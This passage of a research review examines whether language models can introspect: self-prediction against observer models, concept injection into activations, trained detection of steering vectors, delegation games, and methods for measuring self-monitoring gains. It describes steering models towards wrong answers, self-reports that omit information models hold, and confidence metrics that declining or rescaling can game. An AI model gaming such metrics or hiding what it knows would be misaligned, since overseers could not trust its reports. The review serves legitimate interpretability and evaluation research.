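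Testing on questions where the two models disagree puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions one model succeeds where the other fails, so a probe that learned to rely on the outside model's own chances of success, which were a good guide on the full set, is now misled. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the advantage can't come from these questions simply being harder, since that should hurt both probes equally, but this doesn't address the selection effect, which hurts the outside probe in particular. Still, the probe can only be misled this way if the outside model's activations contain information about that model's own success, which would be private knowledge too. If each model's activations predict its own success better than the other model's activations do, then at least one of the two has private knowledge.

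The advantage also appeared in layers that fit the idea of private knowledge about facts. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network, where earlier research had found models retrieving facts. Whether a model can recall an obscure date depends on what it happened to retain from training, and an observer can't tell that from the question. Much of the rest of the signal was in the question itself, where an observer could also find it. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, a probe on those words alone kept between 54% and 75% of its above-chance performance.

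For mathematics, they suggest that difficulty lies in the structure of the problem, which any model can recognise. But all the probes used activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Factual answers took at most 32 tokens, whereas mathematics solutions could run to 2,048, and a probe on the question cannot predict an error made halfway through. The result is evidence against models having private information about whether they will solve a mathematics problem, but it leaves open whether a model has private information about an error once it has made one. The second mathematics set also had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models.

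The study also did not test what the models would report. It found private information that the models could use when reporting their confidence about facts.

### Frontier models against their peers

Other recent studies find a clearer advantage for self-prediction in larger models. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a set of tests called Introspect-Bench, with 796 items in four tasks:

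- predicting a particular word in the response the model would give, such as the third
- predicting how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- working out which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote
- guessing a secret word from clues that another copy of the model wrote

The models had to make their predictions without written reasoning. On average, each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50).

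The dilemma task is the most relevant to reasoning models. Naphade and colleagues first had a model reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it favoured each option. They then asked it to predict those results and, separately, to make an immediate decision. GPT-5.2's predictions were considerably closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate decisions were. They take this as proof that the model has hidden access to where its reasoning will lead. A simpler explanation is that asking for a prediction made the model more cautious. Their distance measure heavily penalises extreme probabilities that are wrong, so moving every answer towards 50% could produce much of the improvement.

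A larger weakness of the comparison with other models is that they had never seen the target's behaviour. If a model starts most of its replies with "Certainly", an observer could learn this from a handful of examples. Without them, it has to guess or assume that the target behaves as it does itself. The result shows that a model is more accurate about its own habits than models that have never observed them, but not that this self-knowledge is private in the sense of Binder and colleagues, whose observers had thousands of examples to learn from.

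Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead of predictions. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its verdict. Other models then tried to predict its verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations from five families of leading models eliminated 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had reached the same verdict, the share of errors eliminated was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. The models that reason before answering could have drawn on their reasoning traces, which the unrelated models never saw. But Google's Gemma 3 models have no such traces, and their own explanations still helped more than the replacements did, though by the smallest margin of the five families,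 1.7 points.

Again, the substitute explainers had no record of the target's earlier verdicts, so some of the advantage could come from habits that a record would reveal, such as weighting age heavily.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ in what the model had to predict and in how much the observer knew.

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Observer learned from the model's records | Advantage for the model itself |
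|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short answers | Yes | 13 to 17 points of accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Song and colleagues on language | Its own word and sentence probabilities | No, but some were near-twins | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Correctness | Yes | None clear |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Correctness, from probes | Yes | Small for facts when models disagree, none for mathematics |
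| Naphade and colleagues | Words, decisions, prompts and clues | No | Yes |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for a verdict | No | 1.7 to 4.3 points |

Most of the disagreement disappears when predicting a model's behaviour is separated from predicting whether its answers are correct. Naphade and colleagues chose open-ended tasks because models respond to them differently, and Binder and colleagues also chose tasks that would draw out varied responses. On such tasks, a model can know a lot about itself that an observer can't guess. Correctness is judged against the same answer key for every model, so an observer can predict it well by knowing the questions. A model might know very well what its next word will be, but this may help it very little in predicting whether that word is right.

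That access could help because a model that can simulate its own answer might also register how firmly it leans towards it, just as Binder and colleagues' models learned how often they would say each letter. How consistently a model gives an answer is an imperfect sign of correctness, but it can differ between models on the same question. The small advantage on factual questions is about what one would expect if most of this information were available to outside observers and a little were available only to the model itself.

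Other results are harder to reconcile. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the observer test with natural quirks of behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code because two of its variables were named "max" and "min", and the error nearly vanished when they were renamed "a" and "b". The predictor has to judge whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 such cases from each model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on these cases and saw only the transcript, did about as well as any of the trained predictors.

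The same two models had shown an advantage in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where the question was whether removing a hint would change the answer. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage on a similar question with a different pair. Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. The effect may depend on the details of the experiment, or private information may only become useful after a model has learned how it behaves in general, which takes few examples if the task always involves a hint and many more if every case is different. Their data can't distinguish between the two. If the second explanation is right, more training should eventually bring out an advantage, and a failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

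In all of these comparisons except the study of explanations, either the models had to predict without reasoning first or probes made the predictions for them. A reasoning model reports its confidence after working on the problem, so it should be compared with an observer that has read the same reasoning trace. None of these studies made that comparison for a reasoning model.

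## Testing reports about internal states

A question's wording often indicates how hard it is, so it is difficult to show that a model's confidence comes from anything else. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model about something the text doesn't reveal. They change the model's activations without changing the prompt, or train it to have randomly chosen preferences, and then compare its reports with the changes they made.

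### Injecting a concept

The best-known test of this kind is concept injection, which Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector $v$ that represents the concept of dust. The model then read a prompt explaining that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. Meanwhile, Lindsey added the vector to the activations $h$ in one layer:

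$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

The injection strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so an observer who reads only the prompt can only guess whether there was one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to notice an injected thought, named the right concept, made the claim before mentioning the concept, and wrote coherently. When tested with 50 random words as the injected concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In most failed trials, it did not report detecting an injected thought. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections produced garbled text.

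Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. It must be internal, meaning that the model doesn't infer the state from its own output. The model must also register the state before putting it into words, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation. A model that has memorised that it is bad at recalling obscure birthdays can report this accurately, but the report isn't grounded. Concept injection, which adds the representation of a concept to the model's activations, tests grounding directly, but its evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect. If the injected concept is "dust", a tendency to say the word isn't enough for the model to answer whether anything unusual is going on, so it seems to need a further step.

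Injections might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. But this bias does occur in smaller models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injections pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" regardless of the question. The shift towards "yes" on the injection question correlated at 0.999 with the shift on a factual question whose answer was "no".

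Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can notice its own mistakes. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 tended to call the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was identical in both cases, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations. This ability could help a model notice when it has written something it didn't intend, but it wouldn't help with a wrong answer that the model meant to give.

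### How easy an injection is to find

Asking where an injection occurred avoids the bias towards "yes". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had models read nine numbered sentences, altered the activations on one of them, and asked which one it was. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time before it had any training as an assistant, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing. The injection was four times as large as a typical activation and was made in the first layer. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when it was made in the seventh.

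A simple probe on the activations at the end of the prompt did even better, at 99.1%. It had already reached 98.3% early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. The architecture carries traces of an injection forward, so a model could learn to report them without any general ability to inspect its own processing. An ordinary mistake, such as misremembering a date, may leave no comparable trace.

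### Unusual states and unusual prompts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. In Lindsey's main test, the trials with an injection are also the only unusual ones, so a model could succeed by detecting something unusual without detecting that the cause lies in its activations. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every response.

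When the only answers allowed were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original kinds of trial, but they also labelled many of the obsessive prompts as injections. Adding a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, didn't fix this. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "nothing". Gemma-3-27B also did well with two options and failed with three.

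This weakens the claim that such models recognize injections as injections. However, the obsessive instructions were in plain view, and any careful reader could have identified them. A model that can't do this may just be bad at the task, so its failure is weak evidence about its access to its own states. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, since nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

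A general sense of irregularity might even be the right signal for noticing confusion, as in Yudkowsky's chatroom story. But neither Lindsey nor Singh and colleagues measured whether this sense occurs more often when the model makes errors.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had trained a probe to separate descriptions of unethical acts from harmless ones, and converted its output for each sentence into a label of 0 or 1. After seeing some labelled sentences, a model predicted the labels of new ones well above chance. But the labels largely matched whether a sentence described something unethical, which any reader can judge. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so its output still depended on the activations but no longer had a recognisable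 meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

They found the same weakness in a task about conflicting beliefs. The labels describe how strongly a model holds on to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contains evidence for Rome. Llama-3-70B was 46% accurate at predicting which of three levels applied. A probe given only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them, reached 50%.

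### Whether a self-monitor needs second-order computation

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access rules out labels that can be predicted from the input. Second-order computation requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Using internal states isn't enough, because every layer of a language model uses the activations of the layer before. Singh and colleagues draw a comparison with ordinary computer programs, which use the values in their memory, and reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

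A model can have privileged access without second-order computation. Suppose injections make activations unusually large, and large activations directly raise the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The model's reports could then be perfectly accurate even though nothing in the model represents the activations as its own. Binder and colleagues suspected that their models simulate themselves, which is another example because a model can do this without representing its own computation.

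Accuracy can't distinguish a mechanism like this from genuine self-monitoring, so Singh and colleagues suggest looking for other evidence. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes in the model should use it, for example to hedge an answer or change course. It should also track the state it supposedly represents even when the usual cue is misleading, such as when activations are large but nobody has injected anything.

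A self-monitor can be useful without second-order computation. Suppose a model's stated confidence depends only on how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible answers. If the spread is more even when the model's answer is wrong, a clinician can use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check, whether or not the model represents its uncertainty as uncertainty. To give the clinician information that an observer could not, the model needs privileged access, but it still does not need second-order computation.

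Second-order computation matters more when people rely on reports in situations where nobody has checked them. For example, a mechanism that responds only to large activations would miss every error that leaves activations at their normal size. But researchers can test directly whether a report is accurate for new kinds of error and whether the model acts on the report, without first settling what makes one state a representation of another, which philosophers dispute.

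### Games in which a model must act on its confidence

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studies models' choices instead of their self-reports. The idea comes from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on some earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or leaves it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. Ackerman had already tested each of the 17 models alone on the same questions to find out which ones it tended to get right.

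A model could delegate sensibly just by recognising questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things go together after removing what other things explain. With one thing to remove, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ could be the decision to answer, $y$ whether the model was right when tested alone, and $z$ how easy the question looks. If $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with $z$, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2, so controlling for $z$ halves the correlation that looked like self-knowledge. Ackerman controlled for several features at once, including topic and question length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

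Many models still showed a statistically significant effect, but the largest partial correlation on any of the four question sets was 0.3. Whether a model answered correctly once before is only a rough sign of how sure it was, so Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one option and high when it is undecided. For the best model, the partial correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5. More recent models generally did better on both measures. Models seemed to do worse on the entropy measure when they reasoned first. They were usually almost certain of an answer by the end of their reasoning, which left little variation to measure.

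Surface signs of difficulty often influenced decisions about whether to delegate at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, because they were associated with better performance. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

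Some of these results reflect bad decisions more than bad monitoring. In nearly every case, for instance, OpenAI's models answered more often than they should have, given how good the teammate was. But the partial correlations may overstate self-knowledge, because Ackerman controls for how hard a question looks and how hard it is for people, but not for how hard it is for language models in general.

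The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question again, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to give a different one without seeing what it said before. Because any change in wording alters some answers, Ackerman also measured how often the answer changed when the model was told only that its previous response was lost. Suppose 20% of answers change after this neutral message and 50% change after the model is told it was wrong. The rate has risen by 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.375.

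At best, models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that Ackerman couldn't explain by a simpler strategy, such as picking an implausible option. Different models did well in the two games, which suggests that knowing what they would answer and knowing whether they can answer are separate skills.

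### Changing activations without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their own activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that those models could succeed by writing, or planning to write, a sentence with the right meaning. They propose a stricter standard, under which a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can access that quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. This definition restricts the observer to text, whereas Song and colleagues restrict how much computation the observer can use.

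In one test, a model has to write the same sentence 50 times. After each attempt, a probe converts the model's activations into a score from 0 to 100, based for example on how positive they are, and the model sees the score. It has to raise the score without being told what the score measures. The design copies experiments in which people look at a fixed image and learn to enlarge a circle on a screen by changing their brain activity. The score is higher for positive activations in one condition, higher for negative activations in another, and random in a third. If a model used the feedback successfully, its activations would drift in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

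The four open models showed little sign of this. With sentences from film reviews, activations in the middle layer became more positive in all three conditions. Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons between the two opposite rewards, across models, subjects, layers and measures. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of them, but it was always small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe's output.

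Forty-five is far more than chance would produce, so the feedback had some effect. The models may also have failed because they couldn't work out what the score rewarded. Lindsey found that Claude models represented a word more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence, so models can change their activations without changing the text. The feedback test measures control rather than monitoring, so a model that fails it might still be able to read its own uncertainty.

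### Reporting random decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how they make decisions, and whether training helps. They invented 100 shoppers, each with one type of purchase to make. "Macbeth", for example, was choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and square footage, and the researchers gave each shopper a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The shopper then preferred the option with the higher total

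$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value on it. If Macbeth has a weight of 80 for square footage and −40 for ceiling height, he wants a large condo with low ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without ever showing them the weights the shopper gave to each attribute. They used a further set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices, or use common sense to infer that Macbeth, one of the shoppers, likes low ceilings.

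The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new shoppers for whom they had trained no preferences, so the models relied on their own ideas of what those characters would want. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
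| Original model guessing the trained weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained weights, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The random weights make this some of the best evidence that models can report facts about themselves that aren't in the prompt. Practice at reporting also clearly improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained. But those reports are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense is a good guide to the untrained preferences. An observer who assumed that most characters like large condos might also predict them well. The tests of untrained preferences also used the same task, with two options and five attributes, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test any other kind of internal process.

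The results also leave open whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose low ceilings may have taught the models to describe themselves as preferring low ceilings, much as a person can know their tastes without watching themselves decide. A decision weight also stays the same from one choice to the next, whereas noticing an error requires information about a particular attempt.

The more recent *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report a much wider range of learned behaviours, but it also leaves the test for privileged access to future research. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions during training, then appeared suddenly. Researchers who stop training too early could therefore miss the ability.

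### Training models to detect altered activations

Models can also learn to detect injections much more reliably than Claude Opus 4.1 did. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, detected 94.8%. None of the seven reported an injection when there wasn't one.

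Detection rates stayed high for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training, but fell to between 1% and 9% for vectors from three methods whose directions were quite different. The drop was partly by design, since the training data included random vectors for the models to ignore.

Learning to detect injected vectors also didn't help the models resist them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five models towards a particular wrong answer to trivia questions. The trained versions gave that answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Under strong injections, the original models often wrote gibberish, while the trained ones gave fluent but wrong answers. Training could also damage ordinary abilities. In the worst case, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

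Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how a model detects injections without such training, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found that "gate" features in later layers make the model answer "no" by default. A very large number of "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to injections in different directions and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

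Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar split between components in three families of models. The models had to name which of ten positions in the text had an injection, or answer "none". One small group of components affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two components in a later layer helped select the position. Unlike Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection, as long as the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

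A default "no" would explain why models miss most injections but rarely raise false alarms. It also suggests that their reports leave out information they have, as their confidence reports leave out information that probes can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Changing the prompt can also improve detection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

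The ability to answer "no" correctly seems to come from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Macar and colleagues tested a later OLMo model at several stages of training. It couldn't tell trials with an injection from those without after pretraining or after fine-tuning on example responses, but it began to after preference optimization. Fine-tuning on the better responses alone didn't have this effect. Since Rubin and colleagues' OLMo model could already locate injections before fine-tuning or preference training, preference training may mainly teach a model when to say that nothing has happened.

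Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to improve detection of injected concepts, using examples of correct answers with and without injections. The vector was permanently added to the activations in one layer of Gemma 3 27B. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. They then tested whether the vector helped with other kinds of self-knowledge.

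| Gemma 3 27B | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising hallucinations in dialogue | 73.9% | 74.7% |
| Recognising hallucinations in answers to questions | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Recognising hallucinations in summaries | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Noticing that it did not write a reply attributed to it | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Mentioning a hint that changed its answer, general exam questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
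| Mentioning a hint that changed its answer, graduate science questions | 44.6% | 19.4% |

The vector did not improve the recognition of hallucinations. Even a gain wouldn't have shown that the model was better at recognizing its own errors, because the benchmark supplies the texts. The vector also made the model much worse at detecting replies it hadn't written. The model disowned fewer replies overall, with false alarms falling from 5.6% to 3.1%, but it also became worse at distinguishing its own replies from others. Under standard assumptions, the detection and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.81 without the vector and 0.73 with it.

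Macar and colleagues suspect that the short, assertive answers in the training examples caused the damage, since the model's responses became about half as long. They expect broader improvement to require training on many kinds of self-knowledge. Neither Plunkett and colleagues nor Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether their training made models better at recognising their own wrong answers. Practice at stating confidence didn't even help GPT-4.1-mini choose between two questions on unfamiliar subjects, so there is little reason to assume that learning to report injections or decision weights would help models recognise their errors.

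## How to measure whether training improved self-monitoring

Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model to report its confidence, and the reports then separate right answers from wrong ones much better. The model may have learned to monitor itself, but other changes could produce the same improvement. A before-and-after study can rule out those other changes one at a time.

| What else could explain the gain | How to rule it out |
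|---|---|
| The model became more accurate | Hold accuracy fixed, or correct for it |
| It became more cautious about everything | Measure discrimination as well as calibration |
| It learned which questions are hard for people or for models | Control for measured difficulty, and compare attempts at the same question |
| It learned its own record, as an observer could | Train an observer on the same number of records |
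| It memorised which questions it used to fail | Change what it knows without retraining its confidence |
| It learned one form of report | Ask for confidence in forms it hasn't practised |
| Extra training of any kind helps | Give a copy of the model sham training with shuffled outcomes |

### Keeping the two tests alike

The model has to answer the same questions and report its confidence in the same way before and after training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the researchers used a probe to read the trained models' confidence from their activations. A probe can extract information that a model leaves out of its written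 reports, so this difference may explain part of the rise. Yax and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, and they were mainly interested in what the trained models had learned.

Marking answers needs the same care. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared how informative four models' confidence was, using a program that checked their answers against lists of accepted ones. The program often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared within a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the marking was corrected, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped to third place. If confidence training changes the length of a model's answers, a marking fault like this could create a false gain or hide a real one.

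Researchers should also choose their main measure before they see the results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports about 100 differences between versions of an agent, but Hathidara had chosen the main measure in advance. Even if training did nothing, about five of 100 independent comparisons would look significant at the usual 95% level, and a researcher who chose the main measure afterward could pick one of those.

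### Holding accuracy fixed

When a model becomes more accurate, its AUROC can rise even if it monitors itself no better than before. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose every question has two options, A and B, and the model's evidence on a question is a number $x$. If A is right, $x$ varies around $+d'/2$. If B is right, it varies around $-d'/2$. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the model picks A when $x$ is positive and B when it is negative. Its accuracy $a$ is then

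$$a=\Phi(d'/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger $d'$ is, the less the two distributions overlap. A $d'$ of 1.35 gives an accuracy of 75%.

The distance of $x$ from zero is also the best available guide to whether the choice is right. For an ideal self-monitor, whose confidence depends on exactly this distance, the formula works out to

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})-a^2}{2a(1-a)}$$

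A model with perfect self-monitoring would have an AUROC of 0.58 at 60% accuracy, 0.71 at 75% and 0.86 at 90%. Training that raised its accuracy from 60% to 75% would therefore raise its AUROC by 0.13 without improving its self-monitoring.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-$d'$, the value of $d'$ at which an ideal self-monitor would produce the observed confidence reports. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, with a $d'$ of 1.35, but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.58. An ideal self-monitor would have that AUROC with a $d'$ of 0.51, so the M-ratio is 0.51/1.35, or 0.38. In practice, researchers fit meta-$d'$ to the whole pattern of reports. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost. A ratio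 above 1 means that confidence reflects information that didn't influence the answer, which a reasoning model might gain by checking its answer after choosing it.

The M-ratio suits only some tests of language models, because $d'$ has no clear meaning without two answer options, and most questions put to a reasoning model don't offer them. Cacioli shows that applying the method to open-ended answers means computing both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 for any model. Even for suitable tasks, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), which recommends meta-$d'$ wherever possible, notes recent challenges to the belief that the M-ratio is independent of ability and general confidence. The ratio also varies with how confidence is measured. Liu and colleagues cite ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 from a study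 that used token probabilities, and 0.62 to 0.92 from one that used stated confidence. Finally, a higher M-ratio doesn't show that a model is reading its own state, because the model could also raise it by recognising hard questions from their wording.

For open-ended questions, Cacioli instead measures the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

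The denominator, the entropy $H$, measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence. The numerator, the mutual information $I$, measures how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer scores 0, and one that always states 90% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones scores 1. The four models Cacioli tested scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia. Small samples inflate the measure, so Cacioli randomly shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the score produced by chance. The measure adjusts for the share of right answers, but not for the clearer evidence that comes with greater ability.

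Holding accuracy fixed from the start is safer. Yax and colleagues did this by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, to predict confidence, and comparing its predictions with the unmodified model's answers. RLCR and similar methods train answers and confidence together, so researchers would instead have to use only questions on which the model's success rate hardly changed. They could find these by having the model attempt each question many times before and after training. Some success rates will match only by luck, so researchers should choose the questions using half the attempts and score the confidence reports on the other half.

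Sometimes the training barely changes accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, the 95% confidence interval on familiar subjects was 0.14 to 0.20 for the gain in AUROC and 0.00 to 0.03 for the change in accuracy. Better answers therefore can't explain the gain in AUROC.

### Caution and discrimination

A model can also improve its calibration by becoming less confident across the board, although this won't raise its AUROC. Caution can look like self-monitoring in another way when models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes the share of questions on which a model guesses wrongly among all those it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, this guessing rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a model gives $W$ wrong answers and declines $D$ questions, the rate is

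$$\frac{W}{W+D}$$

A model that always declined would have a guessing rate of 0%, a perfect score. Even a model that declined at random could score very well. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 90 of them at random. On average it gives six right answers and four wrong ones, so its guessing rate is 4/94, or about 4%. Nothing suggests that Gemini 4 Argon behaves like this, but the guessing rate alone can't rule it out.

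Accuracy on the questions a model answers can help show whether it has learned to decline the ones it would probably get wrong or just to decline more often. Suppose a model would get 60% of all the questions right. If it declines questions at random, its accuracy on the rest stays at about 60%, however many it declines. If it declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong, that accuracy rises. A before-and-after study can therefore rank each version's answers by confidence, keep the same share of them, such as the top half, and compare how many are right.

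### Confidence training in people

Psychologists faced the same problem when training people. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had 61 participants judge which of two images had brighter lines and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions of 270 judgements each, 29 participants earned points for accurate confidence, while the 32 in the control group earned points for the difficulty of the images they could handle. A program continually adjusted the brightness to keep everyone about 75% correct, so that a change in accuracy wouldn't be mistaken for a change in monitoring.

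The trained participants' Brier scores improved relative to the control group's, including on a type of image they hadn't practised with and on a memory task. According to the signal detection analysis, the improvement came from both a higher M-ratio and a change in the general level of confidence. Earlier changes in confidence level statistically accounted for part of the later rise in the M-ratio.

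That link with general confidence matters because participants could score better by learning how each confidence label was scored, without getting better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Carpenter and colleagues converted the four ratings into probabilities of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and scored each judgement as 1 minus the squared error. Someone who guesses between two images is right half the time. If they honestly choose "very low confidence", they score 0.50 on average, whereas "low" or "high" confidence earns 0.72.

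Rouy and colleagues (2022) questioned the result on these grounds and because participants had received no such reward in the first session. They repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and instructions that matched the scoring, and found moderate evidence that training did not improve metacognition.

An untrained language model may be in the same position as Carpenter's participants in their first session. The "before" test should therefore include a few examples and an explanation of how the confidence reports will be scored, so that learning the scale isn't mistaken for better monitoring.

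### Controlling for difficulty

To find out what confidence adds to the difficulty of a question, researchers can fit a regression before and after training:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\alpha+\beta q+\gamma_1 h+\gamma_2 m$$

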